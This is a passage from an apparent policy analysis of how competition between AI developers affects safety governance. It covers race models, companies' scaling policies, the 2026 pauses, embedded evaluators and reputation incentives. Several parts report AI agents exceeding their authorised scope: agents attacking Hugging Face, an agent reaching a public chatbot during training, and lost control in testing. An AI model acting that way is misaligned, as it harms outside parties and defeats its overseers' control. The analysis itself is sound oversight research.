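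This advice needs a large correction before a legislator uses it. Han and colleagues measure social welfare by what the developers earn. In their main model a setback hurts only the developer that caused it, and in their extension the damage spreads among the racers, but neither version counts harm to anyone outside the race. The innovation zone therefore corresponds to the two-firm example with lost trust at 5 and external harm left out. If two developers are each 50% faster when unsafe and have a 20% risk of a setback, they earn 1.2 each instead of 1, so welfare in the model is higher when they are allowed to run. But if each also does more than 0.2 of damage to other people, the law should stop them.

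The point about timing still holds after the correction. Two firms selling purchasing agents are in something like the long race, where detection matters most. A laboratory that expects to reach a decisive lead within two years is in the short race, and a modest chance of losing one quarter's revenue won't change its mind.

### What helps rivals hold back together

Askell and colleagues list five factors that make cooperation between rivals more likely. The two-firm example does badly on most of them.

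| Factor | Meaning | In the two-firm example |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each firm expects the other to govern | Makes no difference, since skipping gains 23 either way |
| Shared upside | Both gain a lot if both govern | Each gains 4 compared with both skipping |
| Shared downside | Both lose a lot if both skip | The same 4 |
| Low exposure | A careful firm loses little if its rival skips | It loses 27 |
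| Low advantage | A firm gains little by skipping while its rival governs | It gains 23 |

Trust becomes important once a firm no longer gains by skipping governance while its rival governs. Suppose buyers punish a firm that skips alone by a further 25, because the careful rival makes it look bad. It now earns 78, so each firm would rather govern if the other does. But if the other skips, governing still yields 53 and skipping yields 76. A firm should therefore govern only if it is more than 92% confident that its rival will too, and few managers are that sure of a competitor. A law could help just by assuring each firm that the other will govern.

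*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar situation between two states that can race to build superintelligence. The preprint, which has not been peer reviewed, is by researchers at KU Leuven, the Future of Life Institute and other institutions. The Future of Life Institute has campaigned for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. Each state either pauses, which makes its AI fully safe, or races, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins. A safe victory is worth 1, and a safe defeat is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. In a catastrophe, both states lose *C*.

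Take two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest, with little uncertainty about who would win. A state that races against a pausing rival raises its chance of winning from 50% to 82%. Roussel and colleagues' formulas then give three outcomes:

- If *C* is below about 1.6, both states race whatever the other does. Roussel and colleagues call this Preemption.
- If *C* is between 1.6 and 8.9, each state pauses if it expects the other to pause. They call this Trust.
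- If *C* is above 8.9, each pauses even while the other races, and they call this Safe Harmony.

When one state is well ahead, the model also has an outcome called Subversion, in which the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. A smaller prize makes restraint easier. If *W* falls from 1 to 0.7, the two thresholds drop to about 0.8 and 5.9.

Roussel and colleagues' argument that self-interest can support a pause works because a catastrophe hits the state that caused it. Firms that harm strangers don't have this reason to stop. In the two-firm example, raising the external harm from 60 to 600 would leave the gain from skipping governance at 23. The model also rules out states that would rather both race than both pause. A joint pause leaves neither worse off, because their chances of winning stay the same and the prize loses no value through delay. Armstrong and colleagues' race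 has the same feature, which doesn't fit a firm that pays 20 a year for governance.

Voluntary agreements look better in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022). In its simulation, punishing all unsafe developers reduces unsafe conduct in the dilemma zone, but also reduces beneficial risk-taking in the innovation zone. Punishing only developers that break a safety pledge they chose to make considerably reduces unsafe conduct in the dilemma zone without that side effect. Such pledges are a good remedy for a dilemma among firms, provided somebody can enforce them, but firms content with the status quo have no reason to make them.

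### Restraint by one firm and rules for all

In the two-firm example, one careful firm halves the external harm, from 120 to 60, but gives up 23 a year. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, examines how much one laboratory's restraint would slow a race among three. When one laboratory adopts the pace that would be best for all three jointly, its rivals slow only part of the way to that pace, so the industry gets much less protection than it would from a common rule.

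Gan also separates two forces that push the laboratories to hurry. Each laboratory wants to win customers from the others, and each takes into account only a third of the danger that its own speed creates. In an illustrative scenario, which is not a forecast, the chance of catastrophe is 75% with both forces present. It falls to 12% if arriving early no longer helps a laboratory win customers, to 33% if each laboratory takes into account all of the danger from its own research, and to 6% under a common rule on speed. Gan takes the 75% from another group's worked example and sets the strength of the competition so that the laboratories race at a speed chosen in advance.

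A more useful result for legislators is that safety rules achieve much less if they leave speed alone. In the model, requiring every laboratory to raise the share of its computing power that goes to safety from 5% to 25% lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to 54%. The laboratories respond by raising the share that goes to research on stronger models from 50% to 75%. If they also coordinated their speed, the chance would be about 4%. The shift towards research is this large partly because the model's laboratories lose nothing by taking computing power away from customers, whereas real ones would lose revenue. But a firm that has to spend more on one form of care may well cut back on another, which the two-firm example can't capture because its firms either govern or skip.

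### Whether care really costs speed

Armstrong and colleagues subtract safety from capability, Han and colleagues make unsafe developers faster, and Roussel and colleagues call safety "a tax on capability". All three assume that a careful developer falls behind, so their results can't be evidence that it does.

Other writers often state the assumption as a fact. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) calls it "faster and easier" to develop artificial general intelligence without regard for safety, citing an unpublished 2022 paper. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) disputes a related belief among policymakers that removing safety oversight to win the AI race will make a country more secure. He argues that national security requires stronger regulation.

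Askell and colleagues argue that careful development takes longer, because money and staff that go into testing could have gone into building the product sooner, unless the tests themselves speed up the work. They are less sure that the faster firm wins, because later entrants can copy the leader's research, see what customers want and learn what the regulator will demand. Some studies find that these advantages often outweigh those of being first. Carelessness can also slow a firm down, and Han and colleagues acknowledge that unsafe work may lengthen the race, which they leave out of their model.

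Experiments with people test only how they behave in a simulated race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants played rival companies for about ten rounds, choosing safe or unsafe development, and falling behind led them to make unsafe choices. This fits Roussel and colleagues' laggard, which races because it is behind. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports that language models playing such games differ in how they respond to risk and to their opponents, and that unsafe play does not rise steadily with the number of players. It describes these results as exploratory. In the human experiment, participants were told that faster development would bring them closer to supremacy, so the games can't show whether carelessness makes real companies faster.

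Evidence from deployed agents suggests that whether competition penalises the careful firm depends on the governance measure. Human approval of every step slows programmers down, while a daily spending cap on a purchasing agent slows down almost nothing, so the gain from skipping each measure needs its own estimate. Suppose that spending caps account for 1 of the 20 in governance costs and drive away no customers, and that a firm would lose 2 in trust by dropping them. Dropping the caps would leave the firm worse off by 1, so it keeps them whatever its rival does. Now suppose that human review accounts for 14 of the 20 and for 13 of the 15 in lost business, and that the firm would lose 6 in trust by dropping it. The firm then gains 21 by skipping review, so competition will erode review but not the caps.

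## What AI companies have done under competitive pressure

If competition erodes governance, the companies' conduct should show it. A company might weaken a safety commitment and give its rivals as the reason, shorten its tests to launch ahead of a competitor, or let its agents do more without adding controls to match. None of these would be conclusive, because companies also drop rules that turn out to be useless, and tests get shorter when engineers automate them. A stated reason is some evidence, but the company may be blaming competitors for something it wanted to do anyway.

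### Promises that depend on rivals

The clearest case is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks that the company adopted in September 2023. As Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the old policy set out capability levels and the protections each would require. Anthropic promised to pause if it could not provide those protections, whatever other companies did, but it dropped that promise in February 2026.

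Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) attributes the change to "a collective action problem". It argues that if one developer pauses while others continue without strong safeguards, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful ones can no longer do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

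Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, it will keep its existing protections against the misuse of its models for chemical and biological weapons, and it will publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. It makes three further commitments that depend on what its competitors do.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
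|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one | Delay until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Delay until it at least matches their level of risk reduction |
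| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

"Highly capable" here means roughly able to compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. None of the three commitments requires a delay when Anthropic is closely matched with a careless rival, which is when the pressure to neglect safety is greatest. The policy resembles the behaviour of the leading team in Armstrong and colleagues' race model, which lowers its safety level as its lead shrinks.

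Anthropic also acknowledges that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". It gave up the promise because it expected rivals to race ahead, so competition can weaken a commitment even before rivals force a company to abandon it.

The claim that a lone pause could make the world less safe deserves some scepticism. Whether it does depends on how rivals respond. In Gan's model of three laboratories, when one slows down the others slow down too, but by less, so a lone pause still reduces the danger. Anthropic could reply that a company that falls behind loses its influence and its access to the most advanced models for safety research. That may be right, but it is hard to measure, and Anthropic profits from the conclusion.

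*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who pushed for the change, offers a different defence, arguing that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The post concedes that readers could easily think Anthropic had bound itself to pause, and that this was Anthropic's fault. This correction should not do much to reassure legislators, because it means the original promise was never binding.

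The new version does add a check for cases where Anthropic goes ahead with a dangerous model largely because rivals' models are already dangerous. Anthropic's risk report must set out the comparison, and its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees, must then approve the report. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which took effect in April, keeps the appendix on competitors.

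OpenAI had already allowed for a similar move in April 2025, when it revised its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. Under the revision, OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Critics objected as soon as the clause appeared (Fortune, 2025).

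OpenAI's clause only permits the company to weaken safeguards, so it is weaker evidence than Anthropic's change. The requirement to announce an adjustment is useful, but OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met the conditions. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership approves or rejects recommendations about safeguards, and a board committee oversees those decisions. If several companies adopted the same clause, the least careful developer could set the standard for the rest, since they would only have to be slightly more careful.

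Evidence of shortened testing is thinner. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time it gave some testers from months to days, partly because of competition. Its sources were unnamed people familiar with the tests. Outsiders seldom know how long a company tested a model or how long it had planned to test it.

### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each also promised to set thresholds above which it would consider a risk intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them.

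Most of the large American signatories published on time, though xAI had only a draft ready by the deadline. The promise to stop is much harder to check because each company chooses its own thresholds and can change them. The promise also makes no exception for a company whose rivals are close behind. If Anthropic, in a close race, trained a highly capable model without a strong argument that the risk was contained, it could comply with its own February 2026 policy and still, on a natural reading, break its Seoul commitments, which carry no penalty for a breach.

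### Firms that use agents

The EY survey described earlier shows autonomy outpacing controls at large organisations. That looks like erosion, but a single survey can't show the cause. A firm may give its agents more freedom because a rival has done so, because it wants to save on staff, or because it underestimates the risk.

In Plumb's figures, the share of firms dropping human review of changes to live software, or planning to, fell between July and August. It should have risen if competition were steadily pushing firms to drop that review. A better test would ask the same firms every year what they allow their agents to do and the reasons for any changes. Until someone does this, the case that competition erodes governance among deployers rests mostly on firms' incentives, with much less evidence from what they have done.

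### The pauses of 2026

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* reports that it also paused work on its next model, Astra. In September OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models to work on safety and security. *People must remain in control of the future*, a post by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, says this came "at a real competitive cost". The same month, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

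Anthropic announced in August that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company's next pretraining run would start in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a new model learns from text.

These cases contradict the claim that competition makes restraint impossible. In February, Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested no single AI company could slow down without help from regulators. By December, two companies had slowed down without that help, and neither had waited for the other. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and two more models on 9 November.

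OpenAI seems to have paused mainly in response to incidents. TechCrunch, as relayed by InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), links the September pause to security incidents, including one in which an agent reached a public chatbot during a training task. Legal exposure may have mattered too. California did not sue until November, after the pauses, but any competent lawyer would have expected such a suit. After a public failure, a company has selfish reasons to stop, since a second failure would drive away customers and strengthen the case against it. Those reasons are much weaker when nobody can trace the damage to the company.

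Anthropic's delay is harder to explain this way. The company told TechCrunch that it made the decision independently of any security incident. It said it wanted to improve its models' alignment (how reliably they behave as intended) and protect their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. The second aim is partly self-interested, because the weights are among the company's most valuable assets.

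*Same Song, New Ticker*, from the critical newsletter Tech Trenches, raises several doubts about the delay. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date, and Anthropic alone decides when the extra work is good enough. It had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" to prospective investors on 26 October, in a list of business risks, and had gone public on 19 November. Its shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines, although index funds also had to buy the stock that day. Still, the newsletter accepts that Anthropic did postpone something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

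A longer delay earlier in the year may be better evidence of restraint. Amodei says Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", an account Tech Trenches also reports. That is a substantial loss, though the estimate is his own and he published it months later. The delay also fits Anthropic's new scaling policy, under which the company is most willing to wait when it is ahead.

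So companies will accept delays of weeks or a few months, especially after an incident or when they are ahead of competitors. But governance in the two-firm example costs $20 million every year, whether or not anything has gone wrong. A company that would accept one pause may not be willing to pay that indefinitely while a rival does not.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In its post, OpenAI also complains that it must make safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. This uncertainty is a serious obstacle to cooperation. For example, Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence of how careful they are.

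In September, Amodei (2026) proposed a partial solution with three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: embedded evaluators in every leading AI company, coordination among companies in democratic countries on safety standards and the rate of progress, and then coordination with authoritarian governments. The evaluators would check whether a company keeps its promises, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Amodei compared them to the bank supervisors who sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Anthropic unilaterally committed to the first step, and OpenAI soon promised to match it.

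The arrangement that followed is more limited than the proposal, but far better than nothing. According to *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report carried by CNA, six METR employees now have office space and company hardware at Anthropic, and roughly the same access to internal systems as its risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks and incidents, but it can require narrow redactions. METR can challenge these redactions in public without revealing what they cover.

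Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic plans three tiers, and evaluators in the lowest will carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in that tier while it reviews one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.

Reuters earlier found that both Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets. The companies also choose their own evaluators, so an evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to be lenient. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praises the companies for letting evaluators in, but argues that they have not delivered the employee-like access they promised, because they still have intellectual property to hide.

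METR's staff could in principle settle some of the doubts about Anthropic's delay, since anyone with access to the company's systems should be able to see when a training run starts. But an evaluator has no power to stop the run. If Anthropic broke a promise, METR could tell the public, and customers, investors or officials would then have to act.

### Common limits and the White House accord

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and argues for slowing it instead. Most of the November essay concerns legislation, but Anthropic has adopted some of its ideas voluntarily. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research into more capable models. Safety work is exempt. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides which research counts as safety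 work, and a great deal of AI research could be classified either way.

On the same day, Altman and Brockman proposed two principles for the industry. The first would limit how far AI surpasses people, though the limits could loosen as safety techniques improve. The second would require a company to demonstrate adequate safeguards before it passes each of a series of capability thresholds. In a 22 November essay, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for shared measures of progress and monitoring, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*.

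OpenAI wants to base the thresholds on perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower figure is better. For a text of N tokens, the words and fragments of words that a model reads, it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

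Perplexity is practical for a treaty or a standard because it is a single number that tends to improve as models get better. But different companies' figures are hard to compare. Suppose two models give the same probability to a page of text. If the first divides the page into 1,000 tokens and has a perplexity of 10, and the second divides it into 1,500 tokens, the second has a perplexity of about 4.6. It looks far more capable, although it predicts the page no better. Dividing by the number of characters instead would fix this, but the companies would still have to agree on a text that none of their models had seen in training.

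Pachocki acknowledges that comparison is difficult, according to TechCrunch's account in InfoCom. He also accepts that perplexity misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. This is a bigger problem when perplexity is used to set a limit than when it is used to chart progress, because a company could keep its perplexity just inside the threshold and still make its model much more capable by teaching it to reason for longer. OpenAI has published its perplexity figures over time, but it calculated them with internal code and outsiders cannot verify them. It has not explained who would enforce the limits.

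The White House accord of 29 September covers more ordinary measures. President Trump signed it with six AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of control. Each company monitors its models during training and deployment, including for unauthorised access to other people's computers. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, an external auditor or evaluator checks it again, and an independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure problems get fixed.

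These measures would have been useful at OpenAI in July, when a team saw warning signs that the leadership did not understand. But the accord creates no new legal duties, though Trump has called it "morally binding". The companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, but the accord does not name a common auditor or prescribe a testing method. A signatory could therefore hire a lenient auditor, pass an easy test and remain in good standing.

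The accord also does not limit the pace of development. Trump and China both rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown, as Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

### What would hold a company to its word

Under all of these arrangements, a company that breaks its word risks little worse than bad publicity. The arrangements differ in how likely the public is to find out and how easily a company could avoid a commitment without openly breaking it.

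| Arrangement | Who would notice a breach | Easiest way out |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's scaling policy | Staff, readers of its risk reports, and a roughly annual outside review of procedure | Amend the policy, as in February 2026 |
| OpenAI's clause on rivals | The public, if OpenAI announces the change as promised | Conclude that the conditions are met |
| Embedded evaluators | The evaluators, who can publish most of what they find | Narrow their access or choose gentler ones |
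| White House accord | An auditor of the company's choosing, who reports to its board | Choose an easy test |
| OpenAI's proposed capability limits | Nobody outside the company, so far | Improve the model in ways perplexity misses |

Embedded evaluators do best here because they are the only people on the list who can look inside the company and publish without its approval. They would also make stronger agreements possible. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei arguing that companies should work together on standards without waiting for legislation, and that permanent evaluators would help by making the results verifiable.

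An agreement could go further and penalize signatories that break it, like the safety pledges in Han's simulation. Han and Lenaerts (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, find that either the other signatories or an institution can sanction violators. When the race for supremacy is short, they find that such agreements produce socially beneficial outcomes in every scenario they consider.

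The two-firm example shows how such an agreement could work. Each firm promises to govern if the other signs too, and to pay a $30 million penalty if it cheats. If either refuses to sign, both are free to skip governance and each earns $76 million. If both sign and comply, each earns $80 million. A firm that cheats earns $103 million but keeps only $73 million after the penalty. Both firms therefore do best to sign and comply, provided that cheating is always detected. Any penalty above $23 million would be enough to deter cheating.

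However, a single refusal can wreck the arrangement, and a firm that expects to win the race, or simply prefers to compete, will not sign. Han also describes research in which conflicts between developers shrink when some have many more connections and much more influence over their peers than others. That pattern might describe thousands of deployers who copy a few prominent firms, but it poorly describes the handful of frontier laboratories, which all watch one another closely.

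American competition law is the other obstacle. Holland & Knight warns that agreements to slow development "raise significant antitrust issues" under the Sherman Act, because a court could see them as deals between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives only partial protection. Participants would also have to consider their duties to shareholders, the safety of their trade secrets and the risk of private lawsuits. Amodei concedes that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support.

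The legal worry has some basis. Alberto thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate frontier AI and that others will struggle to catch up. If the two companies agreed to slow down together, they would give safety research more time, but they might also protect their profits at their customers' expense. Agreeing on a method for testing dangerous capabilities carries less of this risk than agreeing to slow down, and a company that invites evaluators in on its own makes no agreement with a competitor.

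The penalty in the two-firm example makes the difficulty worse. Cartels also punish members that produce more than they agreed to, so a fine that one AI company pays another for moving too fast would look like strong evidence of a cartel. Congress could exempt such agreements from competition law, but a company could still refuse to sign one.

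## Testing whether reputation can sustain governance

Customers can punish a careless firm without making an agreement with its rivals, so competition law does not prevent this. If customers pay more to a firm they trust, and stop once it lets them down, the firm risks losing that premium if it skips governance. This deters the firm only if the premium is large enough.

### What a trusted firm has to lose

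Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, argued that when buyers cannot check quality before they pay, the price must exceed the cost of good quality to give a firm a reason to supply it. The firm then earns a premium that it will lose if buyers find out it has cheated. Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, explained why competitors do not undercut this premium until it disappears. A newcomer must sell good products at a loss until buyers learn that it is reliable, and the later premium repays that loss.

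The same reasoning gives a condition for the firms that sell purchasing agents. Let P be the premium, meaning the yearly profit a trusted firm earns beyond what it would earn after buyers caught it skipping. Let G be the gain from skipping, q the chance each year that buyers notice, and δ the weight the firm puts on next year's profit compared with this year's. A firm that skips governance for a year gains G at once. With probability q it then loses P next year and every year after, a stream worth P(δ + δ² + δ³ + …) = Pδ/(1 − δ) today. Governing pays if the expected loss is at least as large as the gain:

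q · Pδ/(1 − δ) ≥ G, or P ≥ G(1 − δ)/(δq)

A firm that plans to keep skipping until someone notices faces the same condition. With the gain of 23 from the two-firm example, the required premiums are as follows.

| Weight on next year's profit (δ) | Yearly chance that buyers notice (q) | Premium required, $ millions a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 26 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 31 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 153 |

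Each firm earns $100 million a year before governance costs. A premium of 5 is plausible, 26 would require unusually loyal customers, and 153 is unrealistic.

Reputation works best where firms expect a long future and buyers see lapses, and a race weakens both conditions. A weight of 0.9 suits a firm that expects to sell much the same product for decades. If that firm comes to believe there is a one-in-three chance that the contest will end by next year and its reputation will stop mattering, the weight falls to 0.6. A race also makes lapses harder to notice, because buyers have only a few months to learn how one model behaves before the next replaces it.

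The formula assumes that buyers never forgive. If they come back after two years, a firm with δ = 0.9 and q = 0.5 needs a premium of 27 instead of 5. But the required premium is proportional to the gain from skipping a measure, so reputation may sustain cheap measures even where it cannot sustain human review.

### What buyers can see

The furniture maker can test some things, such as whether a purchasing agent pays a forged invoice, but it cannot see how the developer trained the model or whether anyone monitors the developer's internal tests. For that it has to rely on what the developer publishes, mainly system cards (which describe a model's abilities and test results) and longer reports on risk.

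Zvi finds that the risk reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and occasionally Google often contain facts that embarrass the companies. But he doubts that anyone could specify a report that a determined company would find hard to game. And if buyers punish a company for an embarrassing admission, it may reveal less in its next report.

Buyers can use published safety grades to compare AI developers without reading long reports. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index graded seven developers in July 2025: Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, xAI and Meta Ds, and the Chinese developers Zhipu and DeepSeek failing grades. The reviewers relied on public information and the companies' answers to a questionnaire, so a firm could improve its grade partly by disclosing more. A year after OpenAI ranked second, its agents attacked Hugging Face. A buyer could not have recognized that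 danger from the ranking, though the ranking could still be right, since the other developers may have been worse.

Public scoring also does not guarantee that companies will keep disclosing information. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by researchers at Stanford and other institutions, reports that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of the fall came from adding new questions and companies to the index.

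Certification goes further because an auditor checks the firm. AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, sets goals that an auditor can test, such as preventing an agent from taking unauthorised actions. But *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) points out that the standard does not specify how a firm should enforce those goals while the agent runs. One vendor might install software that blocks a forbidden payment, and another might rely mostly on instructions to the model. If both passed the audit, the furniture maker would see the same certificate.

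Certificates could still help a lot. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, argue that an audit lets an outsider check a system without forcing the company to publish its technology. In the two-firm example, an auditor who raised the chance of noticing a lapse from 0.1 to 0.5 would cut the required premium from 26 to 5. The premium falls only if the auditor tells buyers about failures, and an auditor chosen and paid by the vendor may be reluctant to do that.

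Buyers also learn from incidents, though often slowly. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face, OpenAI drops new hack details*, contrasts Hugging Face's detailed report with the seven bullet points OpenAI offered, nearly 20 days after the attack began. Safety and policy experts had already been pressing OpenAI for a fuller account (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*). The public learned as much as it did that month largely because the victim was a technology company able to investigate the intrusion and willing to write about it. A small manufacturer might never have worked out whose agents had broken in.

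If the figures in California's complaint are right, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only about a third of the incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing. The chance that buyers notice a skipped safeguard is probably lower than that, because most skipped safeguards do not lead to an incident in any given year.

### Whether buyers pay for care

Businesses have good reason to pay for a careful vendor. In a survey reported by SecurityBrief US, 86% of respondents had investigated at least one security or operational problem involving AI in the previous year, and 21% put the cost of their worst security incident at $1 million or more. More than a third thought that penalties could take 3% to 5% of their annual revenue if a rogue agent exposed sensitive data, which would be $6 million to $10 million for a manufacturer with $200 million in sales. But these figures cover only buyers'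 fears and losses, and don't show that buyers chose a more expensive vendor as a result.

Customers clearly do ask for compensation. Tomei and colleagues note that some AI vendors have offered unlimited indemnities, which are promises to cover a customer's losses, to keep up their sales. Such a promise gives a vendor some reason to prevent its customers' losses, but no additional reason to prevent anyone else's.

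A few large buyers could shift the market through their purchasing rules. In an April 2025 memo on buying AI, the US Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies to address risk management in contracts for high-impact uses. A vendor that wants such a contract must meet the terms, whatever its other customers care about.

Government buyers can also press developers to loosen their restrictions. Dubach (2026) recounts in *Two Anthropics* how the Defense Department tried to renegotiate Anthropic's bans on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. When Anthropic refused, the department designated it a "supply-chain risk". A federal judge granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction in March 2026 and called the punishment illegal retaliation. The dispute was about limits on how a customer may use a model, not about monitoring or review, but it shows that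 a powerful customer may penalise a developer for restraint.

Price competition makes it harder to charge a premium. The investor Dan Niles, quoted in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic was supposed to save the AI trade. What went wrong?* (2026), describes a price war between Anthropic and OpenAI. He puts their combined losses at $7.9 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and about $8.4 billion in the third. Shapiro's theory allows for early losses, since a new firm sells cheaply to earn trust. But a price war suggests that many buyers see the two companies' products as close substitutes, and those buyers are unlikely to pay much extra for care they can't see.

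Buyers might do better to judge the regulator than the firms. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova et al., 2024) models three groups: users who decide whether to trust AI, developers who decide whether to make it safe, and regulators who decide whether to spend money on effective enforcement. Members of each group tend to copy whoever is doing best. In the model, if regulators gain nothing from enforcing well, they stop doing it, developers neglect safety, and users stop trusting AI.

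Alalawi and colleagues find two remedies. Governments can reward regulators that do a good job, which produces some safe development and some trust if the AI is not too risky for users. Or users can trust AI only when its regulator has proved effective. Regulators in the model benefit when people use AI, so these users give them a reason to enforce the rules. Safe development then follows, provided enforcement does not cost too much. This is an encouraging result for the influence of public opinion, but that influence depends on having a regulator. The furniture maker can also follow one agency's record more easily than investigate twenty vendors.

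### How investors and customers react to incidents

An event study tests whether a scandal hurts a company's share price. Researchers predict how the share price would have moved each day given the rest of the market, subtract the prediction from the actual movement, and add up the differences over a few days around the event. The total is the cumulative abnormal return.

*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) reports that five American firms that had AI incidents lost an average of 21.04%. The wider financial industry lost 0.13% over three days. Five firms are far too few to generalize from, because a single loss of 80% would produce this average even if the other four firms had lost only about 6% each. If the pattern did hold generally, it would support relying on reputation, since investors would be blaming the firm responsible and mostly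 sparing its rivals.

Research on ordinary cyberattacks has more data but finds weaker evidence that investors penalize firms. *Prioritizing Investments in Cybersecurity* (2024) compares each firm's share returns over the three days around an attack with returns predicted from the whole market and the typical performance of small firms and of firms with low valuations. Part of the analysis covers 126 incidents at 48 firms and also allows for shocks that move several firms' shares at once. After these corrections, the average loss is no longer statistically significant. Some attacks surely hurt the companies responsible for the lapse, but investors cannot be relied on to notice when a manager neglects security.

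Nobody can run such a test on OpenAI for July 2026, because its shares were not publicly traded. Anthropic listed only on 19 November, as the first frontier AI company to do so, according to *Anthropic breaks below $83 IPO price as debut rally unravels* (2026). Its shares rose 5% on the day it announced its training delay, according to the Bulgarian report *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026), which cites CNBC. That one-day rise is very weak evidence that investors were rewarding caution, because the shares had opened at $111.50 on their first day and were trading at about $82 five days later, amid a wider fall in technology stocks.

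Sales figures are no clearer. Niles says that the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew by 75% in the second quarter and 48% in the third, when the attack on Hugging Face happened. Customers evidently did not abandon AI agents. They may have moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, but a combined figure can't show that. The slower growth could also be due to the price war rather than the attack.

Investors also have a reason to tolerate carelessness when they are optimistic. Tomei and colleagues value an AI investment with the formula

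RAV = E(X) − λ·σ(X)

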